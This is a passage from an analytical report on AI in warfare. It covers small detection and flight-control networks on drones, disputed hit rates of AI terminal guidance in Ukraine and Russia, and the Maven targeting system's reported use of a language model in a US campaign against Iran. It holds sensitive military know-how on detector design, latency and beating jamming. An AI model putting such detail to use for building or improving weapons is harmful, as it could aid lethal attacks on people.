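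But the plateau may be due more to the design than to the task. Robinson and colleagues built their detector, RF-DETR, on the transformer, the type of network behind language models. Its nano version scored 48.0 on COCO, against 37.1 for YOLO11's nano in their tests, with almost the same delay. Its largest version passed 60, which they believe no real-time detector had done before. They measured the delay on a server chip, so the advantage may be smaller on a drone. The traffic review found that transformers generally need more memory and that YOLO models still process more images per unit of energy on Jetson boards. Still, small detectors seem to have had room to improve through better design and preparation, without a frontier model running on the drone.

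### Racing drones

Drone racing is the clearest case of a tiny network beating experts at a narrow skill. Human racers fly by watching video from the drone's camera, much as attack-drone pilots do in Ukraine. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, an autonomous drone that won several races against each of three human champions. Its control network learned by trial and error in simulation, and the team refined the system with data from real flights. The races took place indoors at up to about 22 metres a second, and the researchers had prepared Swift using a motion-capture system, which records a drone's exact position from outside.

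A team from Delft University of Technology went further in April 2025, at a competition in Abu Dhabi organised by others. The rules banned outside positioning systems, and each drone had a single forward-facing camera and motion sensors. The course was two laps through 11 square gates with openings 1.5 metres wide. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Delft drone reached 28 metres a second, won the time trial for AI teams, and then eliminated three human world champions in a knockout tournament. Its best time was about 16.6 seconds, compared with 19.14 seconds for the best human time listed in the paper.

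The network that flew the drone has three layers of 64 neurons and roughly 10,000 parameters. It ran on the flight controller, a cheap chip that drones already carry, and sent new commands to the motors 500 times a second. A second network, on a Jetson Orin NX, detected the gates in 90 images a second. The team trained the flight network in simulation and randomly varied the simulated drone's properties, often by 40 or 50 percent, so that the network would cope with a real drone that differed from the model. The drone finished both laps of one flight in which electrical interference corrupted half the images, but it crashed on another in which 75 percent were corrupted.

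The version that won the time trial, however, completed only five of its seven flights. The most reliable version completed 88 percent of 43 flights, but its best time was over 23 seconds, slower than the leading humans. The organisers recorded no finishing time for any of the three champions whom the Delft drone beat, and none for the drone itself in the final. An army might accept a crash rate of two in seven for attack drones, because each makes only one flight.

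The conditions were much easier than on a battlefield. The software had a map of the course and worked out its position from the corners of the rectangular gates, whose size it had been given. Bahnam and colleagues point out that humans adapt to differently shaped gates without any training, while their system relies on rectangles. The drone also couldn't detect other aircraft, and in a race between four AI drones it caught up with a slower one and flew into it. No one jammed it, shot at it or moved the gates. A small network wasn't enough to win by itself, since at least two other AI teams lost their heats to humans. The Delft result is strong evidence that controlling a drone at the limits of flight takes almost no computing, so the cheapest chips would be enough for weapons to do it, but it isn't evidence that a tiny network could find its own way to a target it had never seen.

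### Drones that take instructions

A *vision-language model* works with both pictures and text. Ordinary detectors recognise only the categories in their training data, so an operator who needs a new category has to retrain the model. With a detector that accepts text, the operator can type a description instead. *Light-Weight Cross-Modal Enhancement Method with Benchmark Construction for UAV-based Open-Vocabulary Object Detection* (2025) describes a detector of this kind mounted on a drone with an Orin NX. It processed video in real time and sent the results to a ground station. In crowded scenes such as car parks, it did better than an earlier text-driven detector.

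Larger models promise something harder, which is judgement about context. Steckler gives the examples of telling a working vehicle from one that is already a wreck, or a combatant from a civilian. A fixed list of categories is of little use for this, because the answer may depend on what the person is doing or what surrounds the vehicle. Steckler found that systems combining images with language-based reasoning remain largely confined to simulations and demonstrations. One obstacle is delay, and the arithmetic is simple. A drone flying at 25 metres a second (90 kilometres an hour) covers the following distances while its software works:

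| Process | Delay | Distance flown |
|---|---|---|
| One cycle of the Delft flight network | 2 milliseconds | 5 centimetres |
| One image at 30 a second | 33 milliseconds | 0.8 metres |
| GroundingDINO, a text-driven detector, on a server chip | 310 milliseconds | 7.8 metres |
| A reasoning model that takes three seconds | 3 seconds | 75 metres |

Robinson and colleagues measured the delay for GroundingDINO, but they had to run it on less optimised software than the faster detectors. The three seconds for a reasoning model are an assumption, and one running on a drone's own computer could easily take longer. In three seconds, a truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour would move about 40 metres, so a drone steered by such a model would aim at where the truck had been.

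Even very short delays matter at racing speed. In simulations of the Abu Dhabi course with an image delay of 17 milliseconds, the Delft team cut the typical position error from 29 to 10 centimetres by correcting for the delay. This works because a drone's motion is easy to predict over a fiftieth of a second. Motion over three seconds is harder to predict, particularly if the target turns.

However, one model could judge the target while another steers. A slow model could examine the scene while the drone circles at a safe distance, choose a vehicle, and hand it over to a fast tracker for the attack, much as SDG-Track divides the work between its two parts. The delay would then use some battery life and expose the drone to some enemy fire, but it would not reduce accuracy much. The most capable models, though, are far too large to run on a drone, and using one in a data centre would require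 a radio link, which terminal guidance allows the drone to do without.

How much a drone benefits from a more capable model depends on how much the operator delegates. A larger model helps little in the last kilometre if a person picks the target. But a drone that has to decide for itself whether a vehicle is worth attacking needs a much more capable model, and small detectors may not be good enough.

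### Unfamiliar scenes, camouflage and decoys

Detectors do worst on things that were not in their training data. The traffic review warns that most collections of drone images were taken in good weather and in a few places, so a model that works in a Chinese city in summer may do badly in fog or snow. Detectors can also mistake rubbish bins and air-conditioning units for vehicles. The scene can matter more than the size of the model. The same medium YOLO11 scored 97.7 for cars on the roads of Cyprus and 83.0 for cars in VisDrone. That difference is larger than the one between the nano and medium versions of YOLO11 on either collection.

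Robinson and colleagues partly answered whether larger models fail less. They used a benchmark of 100 varied image collections and trained each model further on each collection before testing it.

| Detector | Average score | Score for small objects | Delay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11 nano | 55.5 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| YOLO11 medium | 57.0 | 7.3 | 5.1 |
| RF-DETR nano | 58.6 | 31.0 | 2.5 |
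| RF-DETR largest | 63.5 | 38.9 | 15.6 |
| GroundingDINO | 62.3 | 39.2 | 310 |

Making YOLO bigger hardly helped, but switching to a better-prepared design greatly improved detection of small objects, which is important for drones because a distant truck occupies only a few pixels. GroundingDINO was no better overall than the largest RF-DETR and took about 20 times as long. These results don't rule out an advantage for large models in unfamiliar environments, because every model in the table had already trained on the kind of image it then had to interpret. The scores measure how well a detector adapts once someone has collected and labelled examples, but a new enemy vehicle may appear before anyone has done so. Robinson and colleagues note that, without such training, even the leading vision-language models struggle with unfamiliar objects and types of image.

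A larger model can do worse than a smaller one when there are few training examples. Jegham and colleagues found that the small versions of one YOLO release did best on their small collection of wildlife pictures, while large models tended to *overfit*, meaning they learned quirks of the training pictures that did not carry over to new ones. An army with a few dozen photographs of a new Russian vehicle might likewise do better with the smaller model, even if it could run the larger one.

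Deliberate deception is a different problem, because the enemy looks for whatever the model gets wrong. Steckler recalls US Marines who fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. A person watching the same video would have noticed a moving box at once. A general model might notice it too, since it has some information about what boxes normally do, and it might also notice that an inflatable tank has left no tracks in the mud. This is perhaps the best reason to expect that more capability would help. But a good decoy may look the same as a real tank in a blurred image from a cheap camera, and then no reasoning about that image can tell them apart. A better camera or a second look from another angle would help more. COCO and VisDrone contain everyday objects and street scenes, so a high score on either doesn't show how well a detector would handle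 an enemy trying to fool it.

### Help from a larger model on the ground

A large model can also improve a small one without running on the drone. To train a detector, people usually have to draw a box around every object in thousands of images, which is slow and dull. A large model can draw most of the boxes, leaving people to check them. The small model can also learn general visual skills from the large one.

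Robinson and colleagues used both methods. They started RF-DETR from DINOv2, a network already trained on a vast collection of images, which raised the score by about two points over the previous starting network. For a version that traces the outlines of objects, they used another vision model, SAM 2, to draw the outlines in the training pictures. DINOv2 and SAM 2 are open-weight models from Meta, and neither is a frontier model. A belligerent without access to frontier models would therefore still have useful models for training its small detectors.

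An army could make some of its training data artificially. To train the network that found the gates in Abu Dhabi, the Delft team pasted pictures of gates onto photographs of warehouses, car parks and empty halls, then varied the lighting and blur. They used seven of these artificial images for every real one. A frontier model might produce more realistic images or write the software faster, which could greatly help an army that has to retrain its detectors every few weeks. But the appearance of a tank under branches and netting varies much more than that of a racing gate, so armies probably still need real video from the front.

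## Battlefield records of AI-guided drones

In Ukraine, the small vision models that guide drones have to work while the enemy jams radio signals, hides its vehicles and shoots at the drones. Russia began using attack drones with such software in the second half of 2023, and Ukraine demonstrated its own in March 2024, according to *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), a report by the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank. Three years of combat have produced plenty of evidence, but most of it is poor, because the figures usually come from companies that sell the drones or soldiers who rely on them, and hardly anyone has published a count of misses.

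### From launch to impact

Most small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies by watching live video through goggles. Russian troops often protect an expensive vehicle with a portable jammer, which CSIS says reaches 200 to 300 metres. An ordinary drone loses its pilot's signal in the last seconds of the attack and usually crashes. Terminal guidance software avoids this by steering the drone to the target, provided the pilot marks the vehicle before the drone enters the jammed area. TFL-1, a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, takes over for the last 500 metres, according to Tech.eu's *The Fourth Law secures funding for autonomous defencetech robotics* (2025). A drone flying at 80 kilometres an hour covers that distance in a little over 20 seconds.

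Terminal guidance doesn't help a drone that loses its signal long before it nears its target. According to the Institute for the Study of War, the head of a Ukrainian drone company complained in 2024 that Russia was placing jammers along the front line rather than beside the targets, so pilots struggled to keep contact with their drones from the moment of launch. VGI-9, another widely used targeting system, has a cruise mode that needs hardly any AI. It holds the drone's height, speed and direction until the drone has passed through the jamming.

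Jamming also blocks satellite navigation, but a drone can work out its position with a camera instead. The software compares the roads, rivers and hills below with stored satellite images, Ukraine's defence ministry explained in Euromaidan Press (2026). According to CSIS, long-range drones navigate this way along routes of more than 1,000 waypoints, which planners draw to avoid Russian air defences. The best known is the Lyutyi, which reportedly carried out up to 80 percent of the successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. In early 2025 a person still steered it for most of the final approach, working from a 15- to 20-page plan that analysts had written for the mission.

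Some drones also recognise targets. The maker of ZIR, a kit about the size of a bar of soap, told CSIS the kit can pick out tanks, trucks or infantry from a kilometre away. The pilot normally launches the drone, flies it to the right area, chooses the target and decides to attack. On some drones, though, the pilot makes the last decision only because the rules require it. In The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, an officer of the Azov Corps of Ukraine's National Guard said the corps's fixed-wing drones could recognise and attack a target without a human, but that the corps leaves the decision to the operator.

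A few reports describe drones that attacked without a person choosing the target. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a manufacturer's account of a test near Bakhmut two years earlier, in which ten quadcopters flew towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. Two Russian soldiers died. The Institute for the Study of War relays a Ukrainian specialist's report that in May 2025 Russia was launching 30 to 50 drones a day that chose their own targets. But Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, which draws on more than a dozen interviews, concludes that no weapon yet navigates, detects, selects and strikes by itself. If the specialist was right, the Russian drone would be an exception, but there is no public record of how often it picks the right target.

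### Hit rates and who reported them

In March 2025, CSIS published the best-known figure, an estimate that software raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. The estimate seems to come from interviews rather than launch records. In the same paper, CSIS gives separate rates for ordinary and highly skilled pilots, and the software's benefit depends heavily on which of them it replaces.

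| Who steers the last stretch | Success rate | Drones needed per success |
|---|---|---|
| Typical FPV pilot | 10–15% | 7–10 |
| Highly skilled FPV pilot | 30–50% | 2–3 |
| Software | 70–80% | 1.3–1.4 |

On these figures, software makes success about five to eight times as likely as with a typical pilot, but only about 1.4 to 2.7 times as likely as with a highly skilled one. The second range may be too high, since Ukrainian technicians who work with AI-guided weapons told the New York Times (*The Dawn of the A.I. Drone*, 2025) that the weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than those under skilled human control. If they are right, the software mainly makes up for skill that most pilots lack. That is still valuable to an army that has lost many of its best pilots, because soldiers can learn the automatic modes in half an hour to a day.

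A drone that reaches a tank may not destroy it. CSIS's interviewees expected the software to hit within a "reasonable radius" of the aim point, so the drone may strike thick armour rather than the engine. The effect of AI guidance on the whole drone fleet is also easy to exaggerate. In 2024 Ukraine ordered only about 10,000 drones that definitely had it, out of nearly two million. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* reported that the military wanted AI guidance on half of the drones it bought in 2025, and calculated that this would increase killing power twelvefold. But if the number of drones stayed the same and half of them became four times as likely to hit, total hits would rise only 2.5-fold.

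The Fourth Law's own claims are in the same range. In 2025 it said its module made missions two to five times as successful and added 10 to 20 percent to a drone's cost. In 2026 it said missions were two to four times as successful. DroneXL calculates that if the 2026 claim is true, each successful strike would be 40 to 70 percent cheaper, but points out that no independent test supports the claim.

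Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* relays a Le Monde report that soldiers' first ten test launches with the module all hit their targets. A brigade that bought 100 modules then reported that about half of its first 20 combat strikes succeeded. Both samples are tiny. A system that hits 75 percent of the time would hit all ten targets in about one of every 18 such tests, and ten hits out of 20 are consistent with a true rate anywhere between roughly 27 and 73 percent. The combat result is better than the usual rate for a typical pilot, but gives little support to the claim of 70 to 80 percent.

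CSIS and RBC-Ukraine put the price at $50 to $100, and DroneXL puts it at around $70. Steckler's figure of $300 may be for another product, since The Fourth Law charges about that much for a module that helps interceptor drones detect their targets. That figure would also be more than 60 percent of the price of the company's FPV drone, which costs about $480 including terminal guidance.

The New York Times describes an attack that comes close to a direct comparison between ordinary drones and the Bumblebee, a small AI-guided quadcopter from a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The targets were warehouses near the village of Borysivka, where a Russian drone team seemed to be hiding. A pilot attacked twice with ordinary drones, and Russian jammers stopped both. The third attack used a Bumblebee, which lost its signal on the way down but carried on and exploded against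 an outside wall. It is unclear whether it hurt anyone, though the Ukrainian pilot expected the Russians to move. The software plainly worked in this case, but one hit after two misses is not enough to establish a success rate.

Schmidt's company Perennial Autonomy also makes the Hornet, a larger fixed-wing drone. Rozouvan (2026) reported for the defence publisher Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, mostly with AI guidance. A single unnamed defence source confirmed this but gave no hit rate. According to DroneXL's (2026) summary of New York Times reporting, Schmidt's drones hit more than 70 percent of the time when flying autonomously.

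That figure cannot be checked against strike videos, because units choose which ones to release. NDTV reported that analysts had located about 150 strikes on Russian supply vehicles since early May 2026, by all types of drone. That is a small number compared with 10,000 Hornets, though the two figures cover different periods. Misses are even harder to count. Militarnyi's *American Hornet* mentions some in which the software failed to account for small obstacles, but gives no count.

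### The Lancet's 77.7 percent

Russia's best-known AI-guided drone is the Lancet, a fixed-wing attack drone that costs $30,000 to $35,000 and has carried smuggled Nvidia Jetson modules. Ruzic reports that Russia claimed a hit rate of 77.7 percent by mid-2024, when open-source trackers had documented about 2,800 strikes. Trackers can count only the strikes they find, and crews have little reason to publish misses. If another 2,800 Lancets had missed without being counted, the true rate would be 39 percent. Ruzic concedes that secrecy limits outside checks on failures.

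The 77.7 percent figure for Lancets may not measure AI at all. In a January 2024 video, a Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Breaking Defense reports that Russia apparently abandoned the automatic feature around that time, so people may have steered most of the Lancets counted. If so, the figure mainly measures what a pilot can do with a good drone and a second aircraft to find targets.

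### What a fair test would need

The hit rates all lack a comparison group. Crews decide when to use the software, so its success rate will look worse than it should if they save it for heavily jammed targets, and better if they use it mostly on trucks in open fields. One pilot in the Kharkiv region said in The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* that a hit on an apparent tank 20 kilometres away would have been impossible without AI. He may well have been right, but his testimony can't establish this because he could not repeat the mission without AI.

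A brigade could collect much better evidence with little extra effort by fitting modules to a random half of its drones, sending both halves against the same kinds of target and recording every launch. Nobody seems to have published such a trial. An army at war may not want the enemy to see the results, and a commander who believes the module works would not want to withhold it from half the crews.

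There is even less public evidence on AI-guided interceptors. Ukraine uses small interceptor drones against Shahed-type drones, the long-range attack drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities. The Fourth Law's module detects a Shahed in thermal video from up to a kilometre away and, by the company's account, recognises it correctly about 80 percent of the time, but the pilot still steers the interceptor. The company's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, says that controlling an interceptor at high speed in wind and turbulence is harder than detecting the target. Public reporting doesn't compare interceptions with and without the software. A faster interceptor may also be more useful than better software. Kryzhanivska (2026) writes in *Drone warfare in Ukraine* that Ukraine was getting closer to managing ordinary Shaheds when Russia began sending more jet-powered ones, which fly faster and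 higher.

### Cable instead of software

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones at scale. One Ukrainian manufacturer, after almost two years of testing, called the technology "raw". Crews struggled to get quadcopters close enough to a target for the software to take over, and the software had trouble following moving vehicles. Both armies had instead turned to fibre-optic drones, which unroll a thin cable as they fly.

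A cable prevents jamming and gives the pilot a clear picture until impact. The pilot can therefore aim at a weak point or turn away from a decoy at the last moment, which terminal guidance doesn't do reliably. Armies have used wire-guided missiles for decades, so engineers already understood the principle, and factories could produce the drones in large numbers. But the spool adds weight, the cable can snag, and the drone needs a good pilot for the whole flight. Cable is also impractical at the distances a Hornet flies. For strikes near the front, though, cable seems to have been more useful than AI in 2025.

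The institute's judgement was fair when it appeared, but it was soon out of date. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, writes that AI guidance spread widely on FPV drones from 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones from 2026. The Ukrainian firm NORDA Dynamics had supplied more than 50,000 of its Underdog terminal-guidance modules by the end of 2025. Early versions of its software took control of the drone 400 metres from the target, and by the summer of 2025 it could do so from 2,000 metres. By July 2026, DroneXL reports, soldiers could use reward points to order AI-guided drones.

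Even so, 50,000 modules is less than 3 percent of the nearly two million drones that Ukraine ordered in 2024 alone. In December 2025 the New York Times found that drones under full human control were still far more common and caused most battlefield wounds. The institute had also set a high bar for an AI revolution, distinguishing software that performs one trained task, such as locking on to a vehicle, from AI that chooses targets and adapts without a person. The second kind remained rare in 2025 and 2026, but the first reached the front in large numbers sooner than the institute's report had suggested.

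### The supply roads in 2026

The strongest case that AI-guided drones have changed a campaign is Ukraine's 2026 attacks on Russian supply lines. Ukrainian soldiers call these attacks "middle strikes". They reach about 35 to 300 kilometres behind the front (Farrell, 2026, *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways*). The Hornet drone cost around $5,000, cheap enough to use in large numbers, and carried a terminal for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service.

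The Azov officer told The War Zone that hitting targets farther from the front helps because a tanker there carries several tonnes of fuel, while a car near the front might carry 40 litres. The area Russia has to defend also grows with distance, so each stretch of road has less protection. Azov's crews modified Hornets to fly well beyond their standard 50 kilometres, first used them in combat in January or February 2026, and then sent them along the highways to hunt for trucks.

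The effects were considerable. The Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) describes strikes more than 160 kilometres behind the front and reports that the Russian-installed governor of Kherson restricted civilian trucks on a main road to Crimea. Russian forces advanced by an average of 2.9 square kilometres a day in the first four months of 2026, down from 9.8 a year earlier. In April they lost a net 116 square kilometres. A Ukrainian commander called the role of middle strikes "currently decisive", according to a Reuters report in Odisha Bytes' *From Front Lines To Refineries*.

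But the institute says that Ukraine began cutting the main highways in May, after much of the Russian slowdown had happened, so the dates don't fit a simple story in which AI stopped the advance. It also names other causes. Ukraine had reorganised its command into corps, made its battlefield software mandatory across the army, attacked Russian air defences for months and killed many operators from Rubikon, Russia's elite drone organisation. SpaceX had also blocked Russian forces from using Starlink.

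Even within the strike campaign, AI's contribution is hard to separate from other factors. A Ukrainian drone commander told NV that his unit achieved as many successful strikes in a day as it once had in a week, and credited the Hornet's AI, its price and its availability in large numbers. CEPA, another Washington think tank, reports that Ukrainian soldiers credited a build-up of drones and satellite links. The Azov officer said electronic warfare made up only about 10 percent of Russia's counter-drone effort, with the rest including nets, interceptors and men with shotguns, so resistance to jamming cannot explain most of the success. He said that AI also let crews launch several drones at once, which may be more important. But a satellite link lets a person do much of what the AI does. Operators of Ukraine's Zozulia, a heavier drone in the same campaign, use one to fly it from control rooms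 that can be anywhere in the country.

Russia had already achieved a similar effect with less AI. The Institute for the Study of War reported during 2025 that Russian fibre-optic drones threatened every road into Pokrovsk and Kostyantynivka. Cutting Pokrovsk's supply routes was central to the 22-month campaign in which Russia took the city. In January 2026 Russian drones were hitting trucks up to 100 kilometres behind the Ukrainian lines. Russian forces then lost access to Starlink. The military analyst Kirill Mikhailov told The Insider that this hurt their mid-range strikes, because they now had to rely on "still imperfect" machine vision that could not tell military targets from civilian ones.

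This is one of the few cases in which a side kept its small models but lost something else, and it suggests that the satellite link was worth more than the software. Better computer vision might have made up for some of the loss, which supports the case for more capable AI. But in 2026 SpaceX, not an AI developer, was the company that could refuse a belligerent something important.

Ukraine hoped the campaign would help force an end to the war in 2026, but it did not. Farrell found in September that the drones were still wearing down Russian forces in the south, but that Moscow had redoubled its efforts and Ukraine's advantage was not secure. In November, *Ukraine’s pricey mid-range drones hit Russian vehicles up close again* (Axe, 2026) described crews using some of these drones against assault groups near the front. The strikes probably altered the course of the 2026 campaign, with AI as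 one of several causes, but they have not decided the war.

### Does constraint make weapons deadlier?

Ruzic argues that scarcity makes weapons deadlier. Western armies, he writes, judge weapons by accuracy, reliability and paperwork, and typically take five to ten years to field them. Sanctions and heavy fighting forced Russia to accept more risk. It sent imperfect Lancet drones to the front, learned from each use and altered the design within weeks. Ruzic would compare weapons by cost per effect. In his example, a $30 million Reaper drone that destroys 100 targets costs $300,000 per target, while a $30,000 attack drone that destroys one costs a tenth of that.

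The example assumes the cheap drone never misses and leaves out the second aircraft that finds the target. At the claimed hit rate of 77.7 percent, a $30,000 Lancet would cost about $39,000 per hit, and at 39 percent, about $77,000. Both figures are far below the Reaper's, so the conclusion about cost still holds, although the 100 targets are also hypothetical.

The claim about constraint is weaker. The Hornet costs about a sixth as much as a Lancet and flies much farther, yet it comes from an American company that has a billionaire founder and is not under sanctions. Ruzic could reply that the pressure came from Ukrainian soldiers and that rich countries can copy the habits of poor ones, as he believes China is doing. That is reasonable, but it makes rapid feedback from combat the important factor, and an army can have that with or without a shortage of money or chips.

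In other cases, shortages made forces less lethal. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, told the Associated Press (2026) that they could strike seven times as many military targets in Crimea if promised Western money came faster. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Ukraine lacked computing power and AI specialists, and that a Russian drone centre in occupied Donetsk produced cheap drones that didn't work well. Ruzic accepts that scarcity does harm when it cuts off critical technology or talent. But it is hard to know in advance whether scarcity will harm an army. If the smuggling of Jetson modules had failed, the same sanctions might now be an example of harmful scarcity.

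### Insurgents and weaker states

Outside this war, there are few documented cases of insurgents or weak states using AI-guided drones. The best known is from Libya. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that drones and other weapons, including the Kargu-2, had hunted retreating fighters loyal to General Haftar in 2020, and that such weapons could attack without a data link. The panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 had picked a target by itself or killed anyone. The Kargu-2 came from Turkey, so the case shows that a weak government can get such a weapon from a strong ally, not that it can build one.

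Ukraine is the clearest example of a weaker state using modest AI well, but few other weak states would have its advantages. It had a large software industry, years of combat video, foreign money and access to Starlink.

Insurgents would need much less to copy the simplest systems. The New York Times found that many Ukrainian drones with autonomous features were inexpensive and often ran on hobby computers like the Raspberry Pi, and that talented programmers anywhere could copy them. The lack of known cases may mean only that most rebels don't yet need terminal guidance, because an ordinary drone with a human pilot works well enough against government troops with few jammers. As cheap drones spread, more armies are likely to buy jammers, which would give rebels the same reason as Ukraine to add a $70 module or a spool of cable.

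## Target-finding and planning at headquarters: operational records and trials

Before a drone's guidance software is used, someone has to find a target and decide to attack it. In a large air campaign, headquarters staff do this by sorting through sensor data, drawing up target lists and planning strikes. Frontier models seem more likely to matter here than on a drone, since much of the work is reading and planning, and a headquarters can usually connect to a data centre.

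The Maven Smart System is the most useful case because the US military ran it for years on narrow vision models before adding a frontier language model. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017. Google worked on it until its employees protested, and the data company Palantir then took over, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The similarly named NGA Maven is a narrower tool for analysing images, as Breaking Defense (2025) explains. It belongs to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which studies satellite and drone pictures.

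### From sensor data to a draft plan

CSIS's description of Maven suggests roughly this division of labour:

| Step | What happens | Main method |
|---|---|---|
| Gather data | Drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents flow into one place | Ordinary software |
| Detect objects | The system draws boxes around possible targets | Narrow vision models |
| Merge reports | Everything appears on one map, and patterns emerge from many detections | Ordinary software, with some help from language models |
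| Nominate targets | Staff confirm or reject what the system has flagged | People, using both kinds of model |
| Match weapons | The system ranks aircraft and missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike | A recommendation algorithm |
| Draft plans | Staff ask questions in plain English and receive possible courses of action | Language models |

In 2024 the Maven set-up at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's first director, recalled that before analysts had such software, they spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. Staff also had to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Much of Maven's benefit may therefore come from connecting databases, which is hard to organise but does not need advanced AI.

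Accounts differ on how close Anthropic's Claude came to choosing targets. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. The two accounts may differ partly in wording. A former technology chief of Maven said that language models can take in thousands of detections from the vision models and look for patterns over time. Such a model strongly influences what staff look at, even if it never adds a target to the list.

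### Before and after Claude

Maven's most impressive result seems to have come before it used Claude. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many people regard as the most efficient in American history. The corps used about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in 2003. Palantir and Anthropic did not announce until November 2024 that they would bring Claude to classified networks, where, according to CSIS, no other frontier company had yet deployed its models. Exercises are easier than war, and part of the reduction in headcount must come from twenty years of progress in ordinary computing, but modest AI was apparently enough to do the work of a very large staff.

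Steckler reports a rise from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000 with computer vision and 5,000 with Claude. These figures are weaker evidence than their precision suggests. CSIS traces the two increases to an unnamed NGA official in *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson. The NGA produces Maven's vision models, so the official had some reason to be enthusiastic. The agency's director made a much smaller claim on the record. He said that computer vision had helped analysts sort through 40 percent more imagery in a year, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says*. Both claims could be true, because sorting images is only one part of processing a target.

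Even if Claude did multiply the rate by five, that does not show that the job needs a frontier model. Nobody has published a comparison between Claude and a smaller language model inside Maven, and for a long time those networks had no other frontier model. The official was also probably describing a version of Claude from 2025 or earlier, which would be modest by the standards of late 2026, and open-weight models have probably caught up with it.

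### Was target processing still the bottleneck?

The American bombing of Iran did not keep up the pace of its first day. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* gives more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, swore in a court statement that Maven had enabled strikes on 2,000 targets within 96 hours, as Arab News' *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* reports. If these figures all count the same kind of strike, the rate fell by two-thirds after the first day and then hardly changed:

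| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Days 2 to 4 | 1,000 | 330 |
| Days 5 to 38 | 11,000 | 320 |

A steady rate of a little over 300 a day looks more like a limit on aircraft, crews or munitions than on software. The first day was different because planners had prepared for it, partly with intelligence that was years old, so its total is weak evidence of how fast Maven can find new targets. Large air campaigns were also possible before AI. In 1991 the coalition against Iraq flew more than 100,000 sorties in about six weeks, though it had months to prepare and a much bigger force.

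Processing includes rejecting targets, so the gap between 5,000 targets processed and 340 struck does not show that more than nine-tenths of Maven's capacity was wasted. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in 'Year of AI,' Whitworth Says* reports that the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour with Maven counted targets dismissed as well as targets chosen. Some retellings lose this distinction, including Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day*, which describes American forces "hitting" a thousand targets a day with computer vision.

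How much Claude mattered depends on what share of processed targets end in a strike, and no one has published that figure. If the share is one in three, 340 strikes a day require processing about 1,000 targets, which computer vision alone could have supplied. If it is one in ten, the same number of strikes requires processing 3,400 targets, and the campaign would have slowed without Claude or many more staff.

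By July, processing speed was probably no longer the main problem. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites an Axios report in which sources said that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had told Washington that the list of designated targets "had been mostly exhausted". Iran was still attacking American forces in November, so it still had weapons. Better AI might have helped to find them if they were well hidden, but no model would have made much difference if they were deep underground or scattered too thinly to be worth a missile.

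Speed did help in other ways. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said that AI had cut the time to send threat warnings to cockpits from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, and he credited it with making crews safer. That is a gain in an engagement, but it is unclear what kind of AI was used.

Cooper claimed that the United States had met its military objectives in less than 40 days by reducing Iran's ability to project power. Few outside observers agree that the campaign succeeded. Steckler sees no strategic success, and Turse (2026) judged in June, in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives*, that Trump had achieved none of his stated goals. O'Connor reports that the Strait of Hormuz was still effectively under blockade by late November. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale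 of strikes with victory. Maven was designed to help hit more targets and seems to have done that, but it could not predict whether hitting them would make Iran give in.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit an elementary school beside a naval base in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, though other counts differ. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, and the published explanations rely on unnamed officials.

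Early accounts played down the role of AI. Officials told the New York Times in March that the error was probably due to ordinary human failure rather than new technology. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blamed people. Satellite pictures showed that the school had gained new walls and its own entrance, but reviewers who did not compare them with older pictures would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. The Decoder relays a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. Strike planners missed the analyst's note, partly because the military's computer systems did not share information.

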